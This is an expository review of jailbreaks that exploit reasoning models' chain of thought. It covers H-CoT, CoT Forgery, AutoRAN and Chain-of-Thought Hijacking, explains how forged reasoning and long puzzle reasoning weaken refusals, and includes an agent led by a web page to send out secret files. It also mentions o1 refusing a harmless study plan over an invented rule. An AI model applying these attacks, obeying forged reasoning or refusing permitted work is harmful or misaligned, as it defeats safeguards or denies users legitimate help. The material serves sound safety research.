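# Jailbreaks that exploit the chain of thought of reasoning models

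## How reasoning models decide whether to refuse

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Early jailbreaks targeted chatbots that start answering at once. Since late 2024, AI companies have also released reasoning models, which are language models trained to write intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the answer. Many reasoning models use part of the chain of thought to decide whether they may answer a request. This safety reasoning made jailbreaks harder in the first tests, but it also gave attackers a new target. Three attacks exploit the ordinary way a reasoning model gets from a request to an answer. H-CoT and CoT Forgery imitate the model's own reasoning, while Chain-of-Thought Hijacking first makes the model reason at length about something harmless.

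### From request to answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model generates its chain of thought this way, then generates the answer with the chain still in its context, so a conclusion in the chain can shape the answer just as the user's question does. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of the model o1-preview, credits the quality of these chains to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. With training, the model got better at catching its own mistakes and at dropping approaches that weren't working. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%.

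Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the model receives a single continuous stream of text, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any web pages the model has fetched and its own earlier output. Software therefore inserts role tags, which label each stretch as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The model's own text has two labels, one for reasoning and one for answers. Ye and colleagues trace this split to training, where one reward signal cannot easily encourage both clean, short answers and useful reasoning, which wanders into dead ends. On commercial services, users cannot add real tags, and the software breaks up any imitation they type so that the model does not receive it as genuine.

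Role tags also indicate which messages take priority. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) describes training the model on conflicting messages so that it would put system instructions above a developer's, and a developer's above a user's. In tests of such conflicts, o1 followed the higher-ranking message 78% to 80% of the time, compared with 68% to 74% for GPT-4o. The ranking is therefore a trained tendency that fails fairly often. It doesn't include the model's own reasoning, but Ye and colleagues argue that this reasoning has more influence than any user message. A model needs to rely on its earlier reasoning, which would have little point if the model had to re-derive every conclusion before acting on it.

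### One decision, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a sick note from an invented doctor to give to an employer and get Friday off. The chain of thought might start by restating the request and noting that no doctor has seen the user. It might then cite a rule against forging documents that other people will rely on. That rule would have allowed the note if the user had said it was a prop for a school play, but this user has said that an employer will receive it. The chain concludes that the model should not write the note but can help with an honest message asking for the day off, and the answer follows that conclusion.

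*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's reasoning about a request into a justification phase, where the model considers whether policy permits an answer, and an execution phase, where it works out the answer. The paper offers this as a broad picture, and the two phases may not be so clearly separated in real chains of thought.

A model may recall a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked o1 for a study plan to support a university application. The chain of thought turned to universities' warnings about cheating with AI and concluded that a study plan would count as cheating, so o1 refused, although OpenAI had no such policy. An automated monitor that looked for deception flagged only 91 cases of this sort in 102,443 chains. An attacker wants a false premise that instead leads the model to comply with a harmful request.

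### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Deliberative alignment*, which describes the method used to train the o-series models (o1 and its successors) to reason about rules in this way. The paper attributes earlier failures to models having to respond instantly, even to borderline requests, and having to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples. Previous methods used written rules only to produce the labels, so the model in training never saw the text of the rules.

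Deliberative alignment teaches a reasoning model to apply safety rules from memory. The researchers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data. They give it safety-related requests together with the relevant rules, so that its chains of thought cite and apply the rules. A second model, which also has access to the rules, scores the results and filters out the bad ones. The researchers then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and answers. Without the rules in the prompt, the model has to learn to produce them itself. The researchers then train it further with reinforcement learning, using the same scoring model to supply the reward. The method doesn't require people to write or label example answers.

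OpenAI had already reported that September that o1-preview scored 0.84 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. This version of the test is harsh because it counts only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each request. On OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks and edge cases, the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% to 93.4%. Because a model can score well on such tests by refusing everything, it matters that o1-preview also answered more of the harmless questions that merely sound dangerous (97.6%, up from 92.4%). The December publication added comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and o1 was better than both at combining resistance to jailbreaks with few needless refusals.

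These results describe models from two years ago and matter now mainly as the source of the belief that reasoning makes models safer. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote of reasoning "directly benefiting model robustness". In January 2025, the company's paper *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* reported that attacks became less successful in many settings as models used more computation for reasoning, but it also listed settings where the extra computation did not help.

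The comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview cannot by itself show that reasoning makes a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests, because o1-preview not only reasons before it answers but was also taught OpenAI's safety rules and how to apply them. Some evidence suggests that this training matters a great deal. Kuo and colleagues gave three reasoning models 50 dangerous requests framed as teaching material, without any further attack. OpenAI's o1 refused about 98% of them, DeepSeek-R1 around 20%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fewer than 10%. The test favors o1, since the researchers used its refusals as a check when they built the set of requests. Even so, the other two models' results show that a model can reason at length and still refuse very little.

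Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the results in *On Deliberative Alignment* but pointed out that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models without such training. He wrote that readers should expect new ones built to work against o1's chains of thought.

### Visible, summarised and hidden reasoning

How much an outsider can learn about a refusal depends on how much of the chain of thought the product displays. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, show all of it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has released) can read every token of the chain and also record the model's internal activations. With the full chain, a researcher can see which rule the model cites and when it decides whether to refuse. An attacker can see the same things and also learn how the model typically words its safety reasoning.

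OpenAI hides o1's original chain of thought and shows users a summary written by a separate model. A summary gives the topics and roughly their order, but it does not preserve the wording, and readers cannot tell what was left out. If a service shows neither the chain nor a summary, an outsider sees only the answer and perhaps how long it took, which makes it hard to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. For example, Kuo and colleagues found that DeepSeek's service could display a harmful answer and then cover it with a refusal once a separate moderation system reacted.

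Even a full chain of thought is not a transcript of the computation behind an answer. According to OpenAI, whether chains of thought accurately reflect that computation was an open research question when o1 came out. Asking the model doesn't settle the question either. Ye and colleagues report that many models generate answers denying that any reasoning came before, although that reasoning is in the context and affects what they write.

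### How researchers score jailbreaks

Most papers on jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden help. The rate depends heavily on which requests researchers choose as ones a model ought to refuse, how many tries they allow, and what they use as a judge, which is usually another program.

HarmBench is one of two benchmarks that supply many of the requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built it to make attacks comparable. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, on subjects from cybercrime to copyright. It also fixes the length of responses, because the researchers had noticed that changing the length alone could move the success rate by up to 30% under older methods, which searched responses for set phrases.

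StrongREJECT is smaller, with 313 requests in six categories, and takes more interest in whether a response is any use. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their benchmark has a language model grade each response by this formula:

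score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with no useful content. The researchers checked this score against human ratings of 1,361 responses. Judges that only looked for refusal phrases overrated the responses by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.01.

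An attack's measured success rate can vary greatly depending on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into rarely used languages on three small models. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a phrase-matching judge and 2.7% according to a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria. Many of the supposed successes were the request translated back into English.

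Even a judge with a known accuracy can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected success rate as

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models that an attack really beats half the time. If the judge catches 90% of successes on the first model and wrongly counts 30% of failures, it reports 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and yet the second model looks safer.

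The number of tries matters at least as much, because many papers count a request as a success if any one of several tries works. If each try has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is about 60% for ninety tries at p = 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% using the best of 392 responses to each request, while its rival scored 31% using a single response. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests without any jailbreak, fifty times each with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best dedicated jailbreak in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, though with a somewhat different judge.

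Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of tries. One attack led the other by 64% to 32% in their first set-up, but trailed it by 16% to 66% after the change.

Some benchmarks also include requests that no model needs to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics in one benchmark clearly broke the relevant policy. A success rate of 90% in one paper and 60% in another is therefore very weak evidence about which attack is stronger. Differences within a single experiment that uses the same requests, judge and number of tries are much better evidence, provided the judge is about equally reliable on everything it compares. Some safety scores also can't be converted into attack success rates. OpenAI's score of 0.84 for o1-preview covers only the strongest tenth of jailbreak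 techniques for each request, so it does not mean that 16% of all jailbreaks worked.

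## Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning

H-CoT and CoT Forgery put imitation reasoning in a model's input to exploit the model's reliance on its own earlier reasoning. H-CoT, from February 2025, imitates the reasoning of a model already working on a task. CoT Forgery, which grew out of a contest in late 2025, imitates the model's safety reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. The H-CoT paper describes an earlier attempt at something similar to CoT Forgery, which failed on OpenAI's o1.

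### H-CoT

Kuo and colleagues first targeted the justification phase of o1's reasoning, in which the model decides whether a request complies with policy. They took passages in which o1 had decided to refuse, changed them into statements that the request complied, and submitted them with the request. The model still refused. They then supplied text that didn't address whether the request was allowed and instead resembled o1's execution phase, in which the model works out how to do a task. This time the model tended to skip the justification phase and start on the task. The researchers suspect that training on hard problems can lead a model to overlook safety for the sake of a better solution.

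They measured the effect on Malicious-Educator, their benchmark of 50 requests framed as teaching material. The requests fall into ten categories, including terrorism, cybercrime and copyright violations, and the supposed students include police officers and criminologists in training. The researchers made ten attempts per request on o1 and o3-mini and five on the other models. They counted an attempt as a failure if the model refused or gave only harmless material, such as advice on preventing crime.

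| Model | Attempts | Successes without H-CoT | Successes with H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 500 | 4 (0.8%) | 473 (94.6%) |
| o1-pro | 250 | 3 (1.2%) | 244 (97.6%) |
| o3-mini | 500 | 42 (8.4%) | 490 (98.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 250 | 198 (79.2%) | 242 (96.8%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 250 | 229 (91.6%) | 250 (100%) |

On o1, 4 of 500 attempts succeeded without the attack and 473 of 500 with it. The first number is low partly because the researchers chose requests that o1 refused. Repeated tries don't inflate the second number, because every attempt is counted separately, and o1 was especially strict on these requests. Still, the 500 attempts covered only 50 requests, so they are far from 500 independent tests.

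The paper's abstract describes refusal rates falling from 98% to below 2%, but its introduction says they fell below 2% only "in some cases". For o1, 27 of the 500 attempts under H-CoT failed, an average of 5.4%.

Two older jailbreaks did much worse than H-CoT on the same requests. DeepInception, which hides a request inside fiction, succeeded in 1.0% of attempts on o1. SelfCipher, which disguises the request, succeeded in 32.0%, but the answers it produced were only mildly harmful. A language model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 5, with failures counted as 0. SelfCipher averaged 0.50 and H-CoT averaged 4.30, which works out to about 1.6 and 4.5 per successful attempt.

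The version of o3-mini tested did not display its reasoning, so the researchers reused text modelled on o1's. The attack succeeded in 98.0% of attempts. An attacker therefore doesn't need to see a model's chain of thought if a related model displays similar enough reasoning.

o1 itself changed during the study. When the researchers repeated their tests in February 2025, it had become less likely to refuse the plain requests in various categories than in January, and its behaviour also varied with the user's apparent location. H-CoT's success rate stayed high throughout. Under attack, o1's displayed reasoning sometimes switched from English into Hebrew, Tamil or Japanese, which the researchers took as a sign that H-CoT disrupts safety reasoning. But the display is a summary by a separate model, so the switch may have happened there.

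### The information-theoretic account

Kuo and colleagues use information theory to explain why execution text worked on o1 and false justifications did not. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. In their account, the execution phase looks for reasoning T_E that leaves as little uncertainty as possible, given the request x:

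minimise H(T_E | x)

The safety check looks for a justification T_J that, together with the request, matches the policy as closely as possible:

maximise I([x, T_J]; safety policy)

Injected text resembles the model's own reasoning less closely when it includes a false justification for answering. The model can easily detect that the justification conflicts with its rules, so it writes a new one and refuses. Execution text, which imitates the steps of carrying out the task, makes no claim about policy that the model could compare with its rules. The model would instead have to check a whole line of reasoning, and its training favours continuing towards a solution.

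The researchers call this an analogy, not a formal proof, and they measured neither quantity. The second formula also can't be taken literally, because the policy is fixed and mutual information with a constant is always zero. Without the formulas, the idea is that a model can check a direct claim about policy more easily than a long piece of work. That is plausible, but the H-CoT experiments did not test it separately.

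### AutoRAN

*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of attack, using a small uncensored language model to do work that Kuo and colleagues had done largely by hand. Liang and colleagues tested 154 requests from three benchmarks on o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowing up to ten tries per request, and reported a 100% success rate. They presented the paper in July 2026 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference.

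For that figure, the uncensored model that ran the attack also judged the answers. The researchers then had other judges rescore them. Depending on the target and the benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 88% to 100% of the answers, and LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier, marked 62% to 96% as unsafe. Scores were lowest on HarmBench, where many answers were outlines of the requested content. Nearly all the successes on o3 came on the first try, while the attack more often needed several tries on o4-mini. Hiding the target's reasoning from the attacking model made only a small difference. For example, success against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HarmBench fell from 92% to 86%.

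Liang and colleagues also tried to measure the shift from safety reasoning to task reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They took the first 48 tokens of its reasoning when it weighed the safety of a plain harmful request, and the first 48 when it had received the attack and started on the task. They then calculated how likely the model was to write each opening after each prompt. Across ten requests, the average probability per token of the safety opening fell from about 43% to 8% under attack, and that of the task opening rose from about 2% to 41%. The attack clearly changes how the reasoning begins, but we can't tell why from this measurement, because each opening was bound to be more likely after the prompt that had produced it.

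The same paper reports that training Qwen3-8B on AutoRAN's attacks cut the success rate of attacks of the same type from 100% to 8%. When a version was trained on four narrative framings, attacks that used new framings still succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, so the model had apparently learned to recognise particular framings.

Newer attacks from 2026 include adaptive methods such as the one in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, which evolves its imitation reasoning over many rounds and, according to its abstract, consistently beats earlier jailbreaks. H-CoT is now also used to test new safety training, for example in *Self-ReSET* (2026) and *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026). Other researchers who reran H-CoT got weaker results than the original ones.

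### CoT Forgery

In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recount how they developed CoT Forgery for a contest, which they won, in which OpenAI invited outsiders to find flaws in its models. At the time, OpenAI's reasoning models wrote about safety in a very distinctive style, which the researchers think probably resulted from deliberative alignment. If so, training these models to reason about rules also made that reasoning easier to imitate.

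In the main experiment, Ye and colleagues tested the attack on six OpenAI models using the StrongREJECT requests. Success rates were between 0% and 4% without the attack and averaged about 60% with it. The rate with the attack was above 80% on o4-mini and the two open-weight gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. The attack also worked on models from three other developers, at rates from 74% to 92%.

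Forged reasoning can also reach a model through a web page. The researchers asked AI agents to summarise a page containing a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of cases, except on the smaller gpt-oss model, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

The researchers then varied the forgeries to find out why they work. Forgeries that gave absurd grounds for allowing the request, such as what the user was wearing, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. A model that evaluated the argument as someone else's claim should have rejected the absurd versions more often. In another experiment, a language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing one two-word phrase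 typical of model reasoning alone cut the success rate by 19%.

### Role confusion

The argument's style therefore mattered far more than its quality. Ye and colleagues attribute this to role confusion, a model's tendency to infer who wrote a text from its style instead of from the role tags that mark its source. The model then relies on text that resembles its own reasoning as much as it relies on its real reasoning.

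To look for this inside the model, they built role probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token, and predicts some property of the text. Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for a role probe. In them, reasoning tags always surround text that sounds like reasoning, so a probe could learn either the tag or the style. The researchers instead took neutral passages from the web and wrapped each one in five different tags, for system, user, reasoning, answer and tool. Because the words were identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the tag. For each token t with activations h_t, it gives a score called CoTness:

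CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

This is the probability, according to the probe, that the token stands inside reasoning tags.

Ye and colleagues applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, while the user's text scored 3% and the answers 5%. With all the tags removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% again, and only 2% on the matching measure for user text. The probe had learned only from tags, yet it responded to style when the tags were missing or wrong. They conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in largely the same way.

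That result comes from one conversation on one model, and the researchers note that gpt-oss-20b separates the roles unusually clearly. Their broader test covered 200 conversations and four open-weight models but measured user text instead of reasoning. Inside tool tags, text in a user's style still scored 76% to 88% as user text. They haven't probed larger models or closed ones such as GPT-5.

In the StrongREJECT attacks, forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewriting the forgeries in ordinary prose lowered their average to 29%. Across 626 attempts, half with the original forgeries and half with the rewritten ones, the success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest.

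This trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The original forgeries scored high on both CoTness and success and the rewritten ones scored low on both, so pooling them would produce a trend even if the two measures were unrelated within each set. One of the researchers, who comments online as charlescye, concedes that CoTness does not predict success well within a single style. The researcher also acknowledges that a rewrite changes many things at once, which makes it hard to rule out other causes.

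charlescye regards a further experiment with agents as cleaner. There, the researchers kept the hidden command fixed and varied only the surrounding text that declared where it came from. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% where the probe rated the command least like user text to 70% where it rated it most like user text. The argument resembles what economists call an instrumental variable. If the declarations affect obedience only by changing the role that the model perceives, then role confusion must be causing the attacks to succeed. A model might, however, correctly place the command in the web page and still accept the page's statement that the user wrote it. charlescye argues that any alternative cause that fits the data would amount to role perception or a part of it.

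Changing the activations would be a more direct test. The researchers tried this and got some good early results, but they were not robust. charlescye therefore describes the probe's direction as a measurement of role perception, not as its cause.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) provides some independent evidence from two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The researchers adapted the probes to measure how closely text hidden in outside content resembled system instructions. A random successful attack scored higher than a random harmless input 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. This fits the theory, but the gap on Gemma is small. The researchers had also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions chosen because they succeeded, which could affect the comparison.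 A measure based on where the model directs its attention identified successful attacks better than the probes did on both models.

### Why false justifications failed on o1

Neither account explains all the results. Kuo and colleagues propose that an explicit false justification triggers the safety check. If so, CoT Forgery should fail, because it consists of false justification. Yet it succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained with deliberative alignment, as it had o1. Kuo and colleagues had already found exceptions in DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, where leaving the justification passages in the attack text did not lead to refusals. Kuo and colleagues suggest that these models' developers gave safety a lower priority in training. The exceptions are weak evidence, because both models answered most of the requests anyway.

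Role confusion can explain the failure on o1. The edited passages came from the summaries that OpenAI displays, so they probably didn't read like o1's actual chain of thought, and forgeries in the wrong style rarely work. But the execution text that worked on o1 was modelled on the same summaries, so style alone can't explain H-CoT's success. The content of the execution text may well matter, as Kuo and colleagues believe.

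The two studies also took their requests from different benchmarks, and Kuo and colleagues mostly reversed individual statements, while the other study's forgeries were whole paragraphs of reasoning. The H-CoT paper gives no success rate or number of attempts for the false justifications, so it's unclear how thoroughly the researchers tested them. Neither team ran a better test, which would give the same model both false justifications and execution text, each in the model's real reasoning style and in ordinary prose.

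Newer models have superseded all the ones that Kuo, Liang, Ye and their colleagues attacked, so these success rates do not describe current products. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models could mostly resist CoT Forgery. They think these models resist it because they have learned to distrust their own reasoning, and that the models still can't reliably tell who wrote a text.

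## When longer reasoning weakens refusal and when it helps

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the model produces all the reasoning itself, so the attacker doesn't have to forge any. The researchers concluded that long reasoning can weaken refusals. OpenAI had earlier found that more reasoning often made models harder to attack, but the two findings may conflict less than they seem to. In most of OpenAI's experiments, the model could use the extra reasoning to consider the rules it was meant to follow, whereas in the attack most of it goes towards a harmless puzzle.

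### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

The attack embeds a harmful request in a hard logic puzzle, and the target model often reasons for more than five minutes before answering. A second language model writes the puzzles and revises them based on the target's answers, so the attacker needs no access to the target's internal activations.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on 100 HarmBench requests. They also reran three earlier attacks: H-CoT, AutoRAN and Mousetrap, which disguises a request through a series of transformations. The table gives the success rates.

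| Model | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

Claude 4 Sonnet is the most striking case. It resisted the three older attacks fairly well but almost always complied with the new one. The new attack succeeded every time on four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. All of these models date from 2025.

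The older attacks succeeded less often here than in their own papers. For example, the AutoRAN paper reported 100% on o4-mini, but the rerun gave 47%. Different judges and requests may explain some of the gap, and researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's attack than their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the new tests, so the 99% success rate against that model is based on its own verdicts.

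### The case for refusal dilution

Zhao and colleagues attribute the attack's success to "refusal dilution." In their account, harmful words in the context strengthen an internal refusal signal and harmless words weaken it. After thousands of tokens about a puzzle, the harmful request makes up only a small part of what the model attends to, and the signal becomes too weak to produce a refusal.

The idea came from a pilot test on s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, with 100 harmful requests. The model complied with 27% of them when the researchers cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The last condition changed the prompt as well as the reasoning length, and encouraging a model to work through a task step by step might itself make it more likely to do the task.

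To look for the signal inside a model, the researchers used the refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues had found in ordinary chat models in 2024. One averages a model's activations over many harmful requests, averages them again over harmless ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. Scaled to length one, the difference is a vector v. The refusal component R of an activation h is its projection onto that vector:

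R = h · v

A high R means that, along this one direction, the activation resembles those that harmful requests produce.

In Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers, the direction worked best at layer 25. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from the model's activations, the model answered 91% of harmful requests, up from 11%. When they added it during harmless requests, compliance fell from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal in this model, and R is a reasonable gauge of the signal.

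To vary the length of the reasoning, they had the model write a long chain of thought about a puzzle for each request, then cut tokens from the middle to make six versions, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens long. As the reasoning grew longer, R fell on harmful requests, most in the late layers, but barely changed on harmless ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a weaker version of the same trend between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

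This is the best evidence for dilution, because the prompt stays the same and only the length changes. However, the researchers measured R at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had begun to reason about the request. A weak refusal signal isn't very surprising at that point, and it might recover when the model turns to the request. The researchers also did not test whether the model went on to refuse.

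The next step concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. The researchers calculated

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle in the prompt

The ratio fell from 0.190 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 after 4,000, or about 17%. This drop is consistent with dilution, but the range is much narrower than the 47,000 tokens of the previous experiment. The ratio would also fall if attention to the request stayed constant while the model attended more to the puzzle's clues as it solved them.

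Finally, the researchers switched off the attention heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention to the request declined most consistently as the reasoning got longer. This lowered R more than switching off random heads did, and the heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than the later ones. The paper's text gives the number of selected heads as 60, but the figure captions describe ablations of 6, so the size of the intervention is unclear. The result shows that these heads help produce the refusal signal, but not that they cause it to fade in long chains.

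Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, studied attention across 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B, of which 42 succeeded. They measured the share of attention that fell on harmful words, separately for the prompt and the chain of thought. Compared with failed attempts, successful ones tended to have a smaller share in the prompt, as dilution would predict, but a larger share in the chain of thought. In one failed attempt the shares were 4.3% for the prompt and 0.7% for the chain, and in one successful attempt they were 2.7% and 6.8%. The larger share in the chain is probably a result of compliance, since a model carrying out a harmful task has to keep referring to it. These jailbreaks used common techniques such as role-play, so the finding doesn't depend on long puzzles.

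*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests a similar idea more directly, in models that handle images and call tools. The models refused less reliably as more tool output came between the request and the answer. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced these failures. This supports some form of dilution, although the intervening material was tool output rather than reasoning about a puzzle.

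### Length or disguise

The puzzle lengthens the reasoning and also makes the harmful request look like part of an exercise. Zhao and colleagues' results on GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model whose reasoning effort users can set, suggest that the disguise matters a good deal. On 50 requests, the attack succeeded 36 times at minimal effort (72%), 38 times at low effort (76%) and 34 times at high effort (68%). With so few requests, these differences could easily be due to chance. But if the attack worked only by lengthening the reasoning, it should have succeeded much less often at minimal effort. The researchers caution that effort and visible chain length are related but distinct. A cleaner test would compare disguised and undisguised versions of the same request, each after both short and long reasoning.

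Fu, Shahgir and colleagues came closer to separating the two in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). They tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, either stated outright or broken into pieces that the model had to combine. They also varied the amount of unrelated book text around the request. The figures below are averages, and an answer counts as safe unless the judge gave it the highest harm score.

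| Unrelated text | Safe answers, request stated outright | Safe answers, request inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Hiding the request was enough to weaken refusal without any extra text, lowering the rate of safe answers by 45 percentage points. Adding 64,000 tokens of filler lowered the rate by another 13 points for hidden requests but only 5 points for explicit ones. Some models did much worse than the average, and Gemini 3 Flash gave safe answers to only 55% of explicit requests at 64,000 tokens. The filler came from books rather than the model's own reasoning, so this is an imperfect test of Zhao's theory.

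In the same study, more reasoning made models safer. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers to 12% of the hidden requests at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. The chains of thought of the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggest that extra reasoning helped it recognise the hidden request as harmful. At low effort, 72.7% of its responses were harmful and showed that it had combined the pieces without recognising the harm. At high effort, this fell to 13.0%. Higher effort may have failed to help GPT-5-mini because the extra reasoning went into the puzzle, but neither study tested that explanation.

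Several other papers from 2026 also make the content of the reasoning look more important than its length. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, worked with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They shifted its activations away from refusal in different conditions:

| Activations | Chain of thought | Compliance |
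|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Shifted | Original | 39% |
| Shifted | None | 70% |
| Shifted | Rewritten under the shift | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten under the shift | 48% |

The original chain, which had led to a refusal, partly protected the model against the shift. A chain written under the shift made the model comply about half the time, even after the researchers had stopped interfering with its activations. So refusal in this model depends on more than a single direction, and a chain of thought can push the model toward refusal or compliance depending on its content. *RAPO* (2026) supports this view with correlational evidence. Safety reasoning made up a larger share of the tokens in chains that ended in refusal, and that share shrank as attacks became more complex.

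Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that reasoning often has little effect on refusal. They trained a classifier on the activations of four open-weight models at the first token of the chain of thought, and it ranked a random refusal above a random compliant answer 84% to 95% of the time. Once a model had written the first fifth of its chain, new continuations nearly always led to the same decision, and forcing the model to reason past its natural stopping point did not change this. Turning reasoning on made three of the models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both.

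These results are hard to reconcile with a refusal signal that gradually fades during ordinary reasoning. *First Token Matters* (2026) instead links unsafe answers to a drop in the refusal signal at the first token of the reasoning. One of the models it tested showed a similar drop on harmless requests, so the drop alone can't identify a failure. Neither study rules out dilution of the signal under Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, where the model begins its reasoning with a puzzle and may not yet have decided whether to comply with the request.

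Shortening a model's reasoning sometimes makes attacks less successful. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), attacks from StrongREJECT succeeded less often on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 as the researchers cut the maximum chain from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten, and least often with reasoning switched off. On WildJailbreak, a set of more adaptive attacks, the success rate stayed high until the chains were extremely short. Length therefore seems to matter for some models and some attacks, but it can't fully explain why Chain-of-Thought Hijacking works.

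### When more reasoning protects a model

The strongest evidence that longer reasoning helps models resist attacks comes from *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI. They varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without giving them special training against the attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked stretch of text, where the attacker tried to make it answer 42 or some other wrong number. The attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model used more computation. The same happened in most settings when attackers planted instructions in web pages.

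Longer reasoning also helped against some jailbreaks. The models' safety scores rose almost steadily with more reasoning when tested against 35 known techniques from StrongREJECT and elsewhere. Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much computation it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. When the researchers reused successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

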